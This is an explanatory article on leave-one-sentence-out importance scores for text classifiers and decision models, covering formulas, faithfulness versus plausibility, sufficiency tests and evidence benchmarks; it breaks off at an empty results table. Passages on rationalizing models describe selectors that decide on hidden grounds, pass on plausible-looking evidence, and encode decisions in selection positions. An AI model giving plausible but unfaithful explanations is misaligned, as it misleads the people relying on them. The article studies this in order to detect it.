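# Leave-one-sentence-out importance scores: do they faithfully explain a text classifier's decisions?

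## What is a leave-one-sentence-out score, and how does it select evidence?

A leave-one-sentence-out score measures how much a text classifier's output changes when one sentence is deleted from its input. A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", or "the document supports this claim" and "the document does not". Many classifiers return a label and a probability but no reason for either. Deleting one sentence at a time and recording how the probability changes is about the simplest way to get something like a reason. Developers can then show users the sentences whose deletion lowers the probability most as evidence for the decision.

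The method treats the classifier as a black box, so anyone who can send it texts and read its output probabilities can compute the scores. It also needs no human labelling. It is harder to establish whether the selected sentences faithfully explain a decision, meaning that they accurately show what the decision depended on. The answer depends partly on seemingly minor details of the calculation.

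### The formula and the procedure

Let $x$ be a text of $m$ sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_m$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier returns for label $y$. Its decision is the label with the highest probability, written $\hat{y}$. The leave-one-sentence-out score of sentence $i$, or removal score for short, is

$$d_i = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus s_i),$$

where $x \setminus s_i$ is the text without sentence $i$ and with everything else in place. A removal score of 0.30 means that the probability of the chosen label falls by 30 percentage points once the sentence is gone. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, a recent comparison of methods for finding evidence, use this formula, and the procedure runs as follows.

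1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and note the label with the highest probability.
3. Delete the first sentence, run the classifier again, and note the new probability of that same label. Put the sentence back and repeat with the next one, to the end of the text.
4. Subtract each new probability from the original one and sort the sentences by the result.
5. Keep the $k$ highest sentences, or every sentence above some threshold.

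The label stays fixed throughout. If a deletion tips the classifier over to a different label, the calculation goes on following the original one. Where the classifier also takes a claim or a question, that part of the input stays whole, and only sentences of the document come out. (Deletion is not the only way to take a sentence out; some methods mask it or put other text in its place.)

Scoring a text of $m$ sentences takes $m + 1$ runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one per deletion. The runs are independent, so a machine with enough capacity can do them in parallel. The total work still grows faster than the length of the text, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the number of runs and the amount of text in each.

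Keeping the top $k$ always selects $k$ sentences, even from a text where no single deletion matters, whereas a score threshold can select no sentences or half the document.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier checks claims against documents, and the claim is "Children can enter the museum free of charge". Given the full document, the classifier returns 0.90 for "supported" and 0.10 for "not supported". The figures here are invented.

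| Sentence | Probability of "supported" without it | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visitors under 16 do not pay for entry. | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2. Families make up most of the weekend crowd. | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3. The building dates from 1911. | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4. Some special exhibitions charge every visitor a fee. | 0.94 | −0.04 |

With $k = 1$, the method selects the first sentence, the one most people would pick. With $k = 2$, it adds the remark about families, and with $k = 3$, it also selects the sentence about the building's age as evidence about ticket prices. A threshold of 0.10 keeps only the first sentence.

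Without the first sentence, the classifier would still answer "supported", with a probability of 0.60. So removing the top-scoring sentence doesn't necessarily change the decision. With two labels and a starting probability of 0.90, a sentence would need a score above 0.40 to do that. The four scores add up to 0.31, but the formula doesn't require them to add up to 0.90 or any other total, because each score is a separate comparison with the full text rather than a share of the probability.

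The fourth sentence has a negative score because removing it makes "supported" more probable. This is reasonable, since a fee for exhibitions counts a little against free entry, so the negative score is not a fault in the classifier or the method. Nor is −0.04 negligible, because the lowest possible score for any sentence in this document is −0.10. The classifier already gives "supported" a probability of 0.90, and removing a sentence cannot raise that above 1, whereas a positive score could be as high as 0.90. When a classifier is confident, counter-evidence can therefore receive only a small negative score.

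### Label, sign, scale and cut

The formula uses the predicted label, so it measures how much each sentence supported the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision was correct. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used the correct label from the annotated data instead. They deleted single words from film reviews to find the causes of errors. With the correct label, a negative score means that removing the word brings the output closer to the truth. On their scale, "skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", from a positive review, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The usual sense of each word points to the wrong label.

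Scoring sentences on the predicted label or on the correct label gives different results only when the classifier is wrong, because otherwise the two labels are the same. If the classifier is wrong and there are only two labels, a sentence that scores 0.30 on the predicted label scores −0.30 on the correct one, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The ranking of sentences is therefore reversed. A system in use has to follow the predicted label, since the correct label of a new text is unknown.

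*U3E* (He, Shi and Wu, 2022) uses sentence deletion to find evidence in Chinese reading-comprehension tests, and ranks sentences by the absolute size of the change in output, ignoring its sign. The researchers reasoned that a sentence whose deletion strongly raises the output also bears on the claim, even if it works as a distraction. On one of their datasets, where a statement needs at most two evidence sentences, they kept the top two and retrained the classifier on those alone. In the museum example, the absolute ranking puts the exhibition fee above the age of the building. This helps a reader who wants to see everything that moved the output, but it would mislead a reader who takes the selected sentences as support for the label.

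The score can also be computed by subtracting log-odds instead of probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a much larger change than going from 0.50 to 0.51. Within one input, the two scales rank the sentences identically. The starting value is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on the probability that remains after each deletion, and the log-odds rise whenever that probability rises. For example, the museum scores of 0.30, 0.05, 0.00 and −0.04 become 1.79, 0.46, 0.00 and −0.55.

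That argument holds only if the scores keep their signs. In absolute size, the second sentence's score is larger than the fourth's on the probability scale (0.05 against 0.04) but smaller on the log-odds scale (0.46 against 0.55). Keeping the two sentences with the largest absolute changes therefore selects a different pair on each scale. He and colleagues used another variant, the raw number for the correct label before the classifier converts its numbers to probabilities. Those raw numbers can all shift by the same amount without changing the probabilities, so ranking sentences by the correct label's raw number may give a different order from ranking them by its probability, even if the signs are kept.

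Probability and log-odds scores can rank deletions from different texts in opposite orders. Suppose deleting a sentence moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.95 in one text and from 0.55 to 0.45 in another. The second change is larger in probability (0.10 against 0.04), but the first is about four times larger in log-odds (1.65 against 0.40). A threshold of 0.05 on the probability scale would discard the first sentence and keep the second.

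Li and colleagues measured importance as the relative change in the negative logarithm of the probability. (Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite direction from the scores they report.) On this scale, the first museum sentence scores about 3.8 and the fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores 4.1, so a drop of four percentage points outranks a drop of thirty. Scores can be very large because the divisor is close to zero whenever the model is nearly certain. In one of their models, "masterpiece" averaged 104. Scores cannot fall below −1. Within a single text the divisor is constant, so the ranking is again unaffected.

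How much the scale matters in practice depends on whether scores are compared across texts. Cheng and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict removal scores, once with the scores measured as falls in log-odds and once as falls in probability. With either scale, the model's top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as evidence in 63.1% of questions, averaged over eight classifiers. A large difference would have been surprising, because the training objective compares sentences only within a question.

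The last choice, where to split the text into sentences, comes first in the procedure and gets the least attention. Suppose the museum's web page had said "Visitors under 16 do not pay for entry, though some special exhibitions charge every visitor a fee". Deleting that sentence would remove the supporting and opposing evidence together, and the single score would show only their combined effect. Real documents are even harder to split because they contain tables, headings and numbered clauses. Cheng and colleagues treat each table row or heading as a separate unit. In running text, they end a unit at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and a capital letter or digit, with exceptions for cases such as a single-letter initial. In one contract, these rules separated the clause number "2.2." from its clause. The rules use only the document, not the question or the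 human annotations, so the splitting at least doesn't favour any answer.

They also capped every document at 64 units to limit the number of runs. If a document had more, they repeatedly merged the two neighbouring units with the shortest combined length until 64 remained. This kept all the text, but in the 21% of questions affected, some scores are for merged passages rather than single sentences.

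### Where the method comes from

Explaining a decision by removing part of the input is older than neural text classifiers. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko compared a classifier's prediction for one case with its prediction when one attribute's value is unknown. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied the idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014). They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed at each position to map the regions that mattered.

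Li and colleagues brought it to neural networks for language two years later and called it erasure. They erased words, single dimensions of word vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network) and units in the network's inner layers. Their comparison of three networks on the same film reviews shows that a removal score describes a particular model's response to a word, and that another model can respond quite differently. The word "greatest" had an average importance of 9.5 in a network that processes the sentence in both directions, 5.6 in its one-directional counterpart and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. For "disaster" the figures were 3.7, 3.4 and 0.02. The same paper also searched for the smallest set of words whose joint removal flips the decision, an early case of deleting several pieces at once.

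*Explaining by Removing* (Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, 2021) puts this method and its relatives into one framework. It sorts them by how they remove part of the input, which model output they track, and how they turn the results into a score for each part. The leave-one-sentence-out score is close to the simplest option on all three counts. It deletes a sentence, tracks the probability of the predicted label, and takes a single difference per sentence.

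### Decision models

The newest tests of removal scores use decision models, a kind of classifier that barely existed as a product before September 2026. A decision model is a language model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of options in one pass, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI started the market for them with Jev. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, called the class "System One models", after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision models" and says Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices among listed options, and ratings along a scale. Competitors followed within weeks, including Microsoft-Decision-1, which Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, describes as a model for routing, classification, prioritization,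 verification and workflow control.

TypeSafe has not published how Jev works inside, but an ordinary language model can do the same job. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, give it the document, the question and the options, with a letter in front of each option, and an instruction to answer with one letter. A language model computes a raw number, or logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next. Geuter and colleagues discard all of these except the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ of the $K$ option letters and convert them to probabilities:

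$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

In the museum example, A would be "supported" and B "not supported", and the 0.90 would be $p_A$. Used this way with no further training, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 on a measure that combines accuracy with the reliability of the probabilities, compared with 80.1 for Jev. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score to 89.0. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports a similar result with numbered options. Its unmodified four-billion-parameter model answered 188 of 231 public test questions correctly (81.4%), the same accuracy as when it wrote its answers out.

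These models are well suited to removal scores because they return a probability for each label, which is all the formula needs, and offer no written reasoning that a user could consult instead. Cheng and colleagues computed the scores for 24 models on 3,279 questions with human-marked evidence. Some were fine-tuned decision models, and the others were ordinary language models prompted to choose an option.

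The time taken by the $m + 1$ runs matters more here than elsewhere, because speed is the reason for using a decision model. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) puts a typical decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes its answer. The median document in the tests by Cheng and colleagues had 36 units, so it would need 37 runs. Done one after another, these would take roughly 0.4 to 2.6 seconds, which loses much of the time saved. At the price Willison reports for Jev, $0.042 per million input tokens, 37 runs on an input of about 1,200 tokens would cost only about a fifth of a cent.

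Cheng and colleagues built Jevidence to avoid the extra runs. It predicts the removal scores from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other and are already computed in the first run. Computing the actual scores took 33 to 36 times as long for the median question and 40 to 49 times as long on average. The average is higher because long documents need the most runs. Jevidence requires access to the model's internals, so a user who wants removal scores from a closed model like Jev has to rerun it with each sentence deleted.

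Decision models also adjust their probabilities before outputting them, which can distort the scores. Geuter and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, to reduce overconfidence. With two options, this changes the size of the removal scores but not their order. With three or more, it can also change the order, because the rescaled probability of one option depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the others.

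Their serving code changes yes/no answers more drastically, moving any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to the nearer of 0.199 and 0.801. If the museum classifier ran behind such code, the 0.60 that remains without the first sentence would become 0.801, and the removal score would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.10. Another sentence whose deletion left 0.75 would get the same score. A deletion that moved the model from 0.55 to 0.45 would score 0.60, six times the real change. Anyone computing removal scores on a served model therefore needs the probabilities from before this step.

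## What would make the selected sentences a faithful explanation?

Suppose a classifier uses summaries of rental deposit disputes to predict whether the tenant or the landlord will win. In one summary, one sentence mentions that the case is before the Northfield court, and another states that the landlord missed the deadline for returning the deposit. The classifier predicts a win for the tenant, but only because tenants won most of the Northfield cases in its training data. Removing the sentence about the deadline would not change the predicted probability.

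*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation that shows the sentence about the deadline would convince most lawyers, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier relies on the court's name, which no lawyer would accept as a reason.

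Removal scores would get this case right, because deleting the sentence with the court's name lowers the probability of a tenant win, while deleting the sentence about the deadline does not. The calculation does not take into account how convincing a sentence is.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. The judge needs an explanation because they don't know how the model decides, so they can't tell from reading it that it is unfaithful.

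Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that looked better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

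### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

A short explanation of a large model is an approximation, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and that researchers will therefore keep finding counterexamples to every method. They consider it unproductive to reject a method outright because of such counterexamples, and would rather ask how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. For removal scores, this means asking which classifiers and documents they are accurate enough to be used on.

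Jacovi and Goldberg identify assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without necessarily endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Removal scores depend only on the model's probabilities, so they pass this test if "the same predictions" means the same probabilities on every text, including shortened ones. They can fail it if only the labels have to match, since two models may choose the same labels with different probabilities.

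Some tests also assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. Others assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Any list with one score per sentence relies on this independence, but sentences in ordinary prose often depend on their neighbours.

### Influence and support

There is a related distinction between text that influenced an output and text that supports it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call supporting text corroborative. A source corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. Corroboration doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

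A source is contributive if the output would have been different without it. The formal definition concerns training data and compares a model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues extend it to input text by asking what the model would output if that text were absent. A removal score measures how the output changes when one sentence is absent. In the deposit case, the deadline corroborates the prediction and the court's name contributes to it.

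Worledge and colleagues also distinguish a change in the model's numbers from a change in what its answer means. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, switching to "3,475,000 meters" changes the words but not the meaning, while switching to "At least 3,000 kilometers" changes both. A removal score reflects any change in probability, whether or not the label changes. The museum sentence about visitors under 16 scored 0.30, but the classifier still answered "supported" without it, so the sentence did not contribute by the stricter standard, which requires a change in meaning.

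Removal scores measure how much each sentence influences the classifier's decision, but people also use them to find supporting evidence. Cheng and colleagues, who train Jevidence to predict these scores, write that they want evidence relevant to the question, whatever the model answered. A developer could present the top-ranked sentence as the reason for a decision or as a place to check it. Only the first use requires faithfulness, because a sentence that lets a user verify the answer is useful even if the classifier ignored it.

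### Four claims a reader may take from a high score

Users rarely get a definition along with a highlighted sentence, so they supply their own. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list eight claims that a reader could attach to highlighted text, among them that it supports the decision, that it suffices for the decision, and that it includes everything that informed the decision. For removal scores, four claims matter most:

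1. Deleting this sentence changes this output.
2. The model relied on this sentence.
3. The unselected sentences did not matter.
4. The selected sentences alone would produce the same decision.

The calculation shows only that deleting the sentence changes the output, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier with and without the sentence. The result holds for this text, this model and this removal operator (the way of taking the sentence out). Deleting the same sentence from another text may not change the output.

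To conclude that the model relied on the sentence, we also need to know why deleting it changed the probability. Deleting a sentence removes its content, but it also shortens the text and may leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and the model may be reacting to those changes instead. Even when the missing content is responsible, a sentence can contain several facts. Suppose the summary had read "The Northfield court heard that the landlord missed the deadline for returning the deposit", and the classifier had used the court's name. Deleting this sentence would lower the probability of a tenant win, and the score would correctly report that drop, but most readers would wrongly attribute it to the missed deadline. Changing only the name of the court would reveal the mistake.

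Unselected sentences may have mattered despite their low scores. With $k = 1$, the museum example leaves out the remark about families, which scored 0.05, and the exhibition fee, which scored −0.04, though both had some effect. Even sentences that all score zero may matter as a group, because each is scored with all the others still in the text. In the simplest case, two sentences repeat each other, so deleting either one leaves the same information available to the classifier. Ruling out such effects completely would require deleting the unselected sentences in every combination. For a document of 36 sentences with one selected, that is more than 34 billion combinations.

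We can test whether the selected sentences alone would produce the same decision by running the classifier once more, on a text that contains only those sentences. Even if the output barely changes, the unselected sentences may have mattered, because this run removes them all at once and their effects can cancel out. For example, the remark about families and the exhibition fee might push the output in opposite directions.

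### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting a sentence tests whether it is necessary for the decision, and keeping only that sentence tests whether it is sufficient. Two examples from *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) illustrate that a sentence can be one without being the other. One claim in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, is that Joan Crawford has had four marriages. A sentence in the article states that she married four times, and the next recounts how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence is sufficient, so neither is necessary. One question in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, is what we see when we see lightning. The passage explains in one sentence that electrons are eventually discharged and then adds in another, "This is what we see as lightning". The answer requires both sentences, so each is necessary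 but not sufficient.

If a classifier read these texts as people do, the two Crawford sentences would get low removal scores and the two lightning sentences would get high ones. Removal scores are therefore higher for evidence that the text states only once.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, define both quantities side by side for the sentences that a language model cites. Applied to a classifier's label $\hat{y}$ and a set of selected sentences $E$, their definitions become

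$$\text{drop} = \log p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(\hat{y} \mid E) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

A large drop means that the decision needs the selected sentences. A hold near zero or above means that they are enough by themselves. If $E$ is a single sentence, the drop is its removal score on a logarithmic scale. For the museum sentence about visitors under 16, whose deletion takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the drop is 0.41. If the classifier returned 0.88 for that sentence alone, the hold would be −0.02, so the sentence would be almost fully sufficient. (Common tests of faithfulness use the same two ideas, under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency.)

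Chuang and colleagues add the drop and the hold to get a single reward for choosing citations. The probability on the full text cancels, which leaves $\log p(\hat{y} \mid E) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus E)$. The sum is convenient for ranking citations, but it cannot establish either necessity or sufficiency, because a large drop can offset a poor hold.

Sufficiency alone is a weak guide to what decided a case. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained a "judge" model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. They then assigned a program, which they call an agent, to each answer option $a$ of a question $q$. The agent looks for the sentence that would make its option most probable if the judge received that sentence in place of the passage:

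$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \; p(a \mid s, q).$$

Some agents tried every sentence, while others learned to predict which one would work best. Each agent had to defend its option whether or not it was correct.

One of their datasets, DREAM, contains questions about dialogues, with three options per question. Sentences chosen by trying every one in the dialogue led the most accurate judge to choose the agent's option 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Only one option in three is correct, so the judge must have accepted at least about 70% of the wrong ones. For a dialogue about the future, three different sentences each made the judge more than 99% confident in a different answer. A search can therefore find a sufficient sentence even for an answer that the model would never give on the full text. This means that finding one for the answer it did give is little evidence of what that answer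 depended on.

Many of the agents' sentences also swayed people. On RACE, a set of school exam questions with four options, people who saw only a sentence selected by the best learned agent chose that agent's option 42.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% when other people selected the sentence. For wrong options, the agent's sentence raised the share of people choosing the option from 15.8% with no sentence to 31.1%. Other sentences swayed only the judge. For example, when a question asked for the former name of a tower, agents found sentences that led the judge to choose wrong names, even though the sentences didn't support those names.

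Sometimes the judge did not need the passage. One question asked which statement about deserts was not true, and the judge chose the statement that there were no living things in them, whichever agent's sentence it received. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the wording, because statements with "never" or "there aren't any" are often false. Every sentence would pass a sufficiency test here, so the test also needs a run with the question alone. Removal scores are not direct evidence of such a shortcut, because the question is never removed, though uniformly low scores would be a hint.

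### Models that select sentences and decide from those alone

A developer can also build a classifier from a selector, which picks part of the text, and a predictor, which returns the label. The predictor receives only the selected part, so the fourth claim is true by construction. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016).

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found a simpler way to train such models. They trained an ordinary classifier on full texts, scored the importance of each word, and then trained a second classifier on only the highest-scoring words. The importance scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the second makes the final decision. With 30% of each film review, the second classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision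 and recall) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for full reviews. With 20% of the words in single sentences from reviews, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.90 for full sentences.

Glockner and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences, with one network as both selector and predictor. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. It reads the claim together with one sentence at a time, and once with no sentence, in case the claim alone gives the answer away. For sentence $i$ it computes a raw number $z_{i,y}$ for each label $y$, and the largest of these is its confidence, $c_i = \max_y z_{i,y}$. If $\ell_i$ is the error of the prediction from sentence $i$, training minimizes

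$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most confident sentences. The weights add up to 1, so the network can't ignore every sentence. It can reduce the sum only by assigning high confidence to sentences that lead to the correct label. In use, it picks the sentence with the highest confidence and returns that sentence's label. This requires no marked evidence, although the researchers also trained a version with it. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

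| Dataset | BERT on the full text | One selected sentence | One selected sentence, trained with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 90.1 | 60.6 | 85.8 |

On FEVER, selecting one sentence barely reduced accuracy, but without training on marked evidence the network got both the label and the evidence right in only 72.2% of cases. The MultiRC result looks too good, because annotators had marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. Glockner and colleagues found that the network often chose sentences that shared words with the proposed answer, so part of the dataset could be solved without combining sentences. The method failed on film reviews because reviewers weigh good points against bad. One review praises the actors for several sentences before concluding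 that the film fails, and no single sentence can represent that balance. Without training on marked evidence, the network correctly classified 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones.

Because this network reads the sentences separately, deleting an unselected one cannot change the decision. The label is based entirely on the selected sentence, yet that sentence's removal score could be close to zero if the next-best sentence gives the same label with a similar probability. However, reading the sentences separately also prevents the network from using one sentence to work out who "she" is in the next. The selection also doesn't show which words mattered within the sentence, and the network may have used only one of them.

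The selection itself remains unexplained. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why it selected a particular extract, or how the predictor uses it. Glockner and colleagues' network chooses the sentence and the label together, by taking the highest number over all sentences and labels. For a mixed film review, the user sees the selected sentence but not the sentences that ranked below it.

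Jacovi and Goldberg develop this objection in their follow-up paper. A selector that reads the full text can make the decision itself and then pass on whatever will make the predictor output the same decision. They imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to select the kind of evidence a human would, so it passes on "disappointed". This is the same problem as in the example of the court's name and the missed deadline, but here the model counts as faithful by construction.

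Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selections can carry hidden information by training another classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 design and 54.2% for the method of Jain and colleagues, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, but this does not prove that the predictors used it.

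Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example, which they say they cherry-picked, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Given a review that praised a beer's appearance, the selector passed on only a full stop, and the predictor returned "positive". In another experiment, the selector picked a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a model trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. This suggests that the fragments contained little sentiment and the predictor had learned something else. Because the selection was random and the predictor's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, the result is better evidence that predictors can memorise meaningless fragments than that selectors and predictors develop a shared code.

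Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first predicts a label from the full text. A selector then finds a part of the text that leads the same predictor to the same label, and a further run verifies that it does. Because the label is already set, the selector can no longer influence it or reduce accuracy. The selected text is sufficient for the decision, but it may leave out other text that mattered.

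A system based on removal scores can do the same by running the classifier once more on only its top-ranked sentences. If the label stays the same, those sentences are enough to produce it, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If the label changes, the system can add the next sentence and try again. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained their predictor on texts with random parts masked to prepare it for such partial inputs, but most classifiers are not trained this way.

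## How often do the top-scoring sentences match the evidence people marked?

Researchers often test a method for selecting evidence by comparing the sentences it selects with those that people marked as supporting the correct answer. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because the annotators judged only the text and the question, not any classifier. It still shows how often the selected sentences would help a user check a decision.

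### Where the marked evidence comes from

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with marked evidence into a common format. Three of them are MultiRC, FEVER and Evidence Inference. In Evidence Inference, a reader decides from a clinical trial report whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered, or did not significantly change an outcome. The other four contain film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and two kinds of very short text.

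Two people marking the same text rarely choose exactly the same words. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.62 for the Wikipedia questions, 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.85 for FEVER, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

Incomplete marking is a bigger problem for testing removal scores. Annotators generally mark enough text to justify the answer, but not necessarily all the text that would justify it. If a trial report gives its main result in the abstract and again in the discussion, an annotator may mark only one of the two passages. A method that selects the other gets no credit, though that passage would be just as helpful to a user. DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence for parts of three datasets, and medical doctors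 did this for Evidence Inference.

### The questions in the Jevidence benchmark

Cheng and colleagues tested removal scores on seven datasets, two of which are also in ERASER. They turned each example into a document, a question and a fixed set of options. For FinQA, which asks for a number from a financial report, they made three wrong options by altering the correct calculation or its result. From ConditionalQA, which is about government guidance, they kept only questions with an unconditional yes or no answer.

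| Dataset | What the model decides | Questions | Median sentences per document | Average marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer about a passage correct? | 598 | 14 | 2.3 |
| SciFact | Does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it, or neither? | 354 | 9 | 1.8 |
| ContractNLI | Does a contract imply a statement, contradict it, or not mention it? | 206 | 64 | 1.8 |
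| HotpotQA | How do two things compare? | 598 | 48 | 2.4 |
| FinQA | Which of four numbers is correct? | 551 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome? | 527 | 51 | 2.5 |
| ConditionalQA | Is the answer yes or no for someone in this situation? | 445 | 64 | 3.7 |

Cheng and colleagues left out every question without marked evidence. That probably excludes most contracts that don't mention the statement in question, since annotators would find nothing to mark in them. A method that always selects its top $k$ sentences would still present sentences from those contracts as evidence, and this benchmark does not measure how often that happens.

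### Matching marked text to sentences

Annotators don't always mark whole sentences, so a test needs a rule for deciding which sentences count as marked. Cheng and colleagues count a sentence $u$ as marked if it overlaps a marked passage $u'$ by at least half the length of the shorter of the two:

$$|u \cap u'| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|u|, |u'|),$$

where the lengths are in characters. Suppose an annotator marks 40 characters inside a sentence of 200. The overlap is 40 and the threshold is 20, so the whole sentence counts. If a marked passage of 100 characters covers the last 55 characters of one long sentence and the first 45 of the next, only the earlier sentence counts.

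ERASER's rule for partial matches is stricter. It divides the number of words that both selections share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and requires a result above 0.5. If people marked eight words in a forty-word sentence, a method that selected the whole sentence would score 0.2 and fail. Methods that return whole sentences therefore do better under the Jevidence benchmark's rule. That rule seems reasonable when the aim is to direct a reader to the right sentence, but the difference between the rules makes scores from the two benchmarks hard to compare.

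After the conversion, every marked passage matches at least one sentence, and 99.9% of the marked text lies inside sentences counted as marked. However, 2.9% of the sentences counted as marked consist mostly of text that no annotator marked, and this rises to 10.8% for contracts. A stray clause number such as "2.2." would also count as evidence if the marked passage included it, so a method could score a hit by selecting just those four characters.

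### Hit@1, Recall@5 and AUROC

Cheng and colleagues score each ranking in three ways and average the results over all questions.

Hit@1 is 1 if the top-ranked sentence is one that people marked as evidence and 0 otherwise. Its average over many questions is the share of questions for which a user shown only the top-ranked sentence would see marked evidence.

Recall@5 is the share of marked sentences that appear among the five top-scoring sentences. If annotators marked four sentences and the top five include three of them, recall@5 is 0.75. It can't reach 1 for a question with more than five marked sentences.

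AUROC uses the whole ranking. For each question, it compares every marked sentence with every unmarked one and gives the share of pairs in which the marked sentence scores higher. A random order gets about 0.5 and a perfect order gets 1.

The three measures can disagree. Suppose annotators marked two of a document's ten sentences. One method ranks those two 1st and 7th, and another ranks them 2nd and 3rd.

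| Ranks of the two marked sentences | Hit@1 | Recall@5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 7th | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Pairing each of the two marked sentences with each of the eight unmarked ones gives 16 pairs. The first method ranks the marked sentences 1 and 7, so one ranks above all eight unmarked sentences and the other above three, which gives 11 out of 16. The second method ranks them 2 and 3, so each ranks above seven, which gives 14 out of 16. The first method is better for a user who sees only the top sentence, because that sentence is marked, but the second is better for a user who sees the top five, because they include both marked sentences.

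### Results for removal scores

The eight main models are four prompted language models and the decision models that Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned from them without using any marked evidence. The two simple rankings used for comparison are a random order and BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. All figures are percentages.

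| Ranking method and model | Hit@1 | Recall@5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
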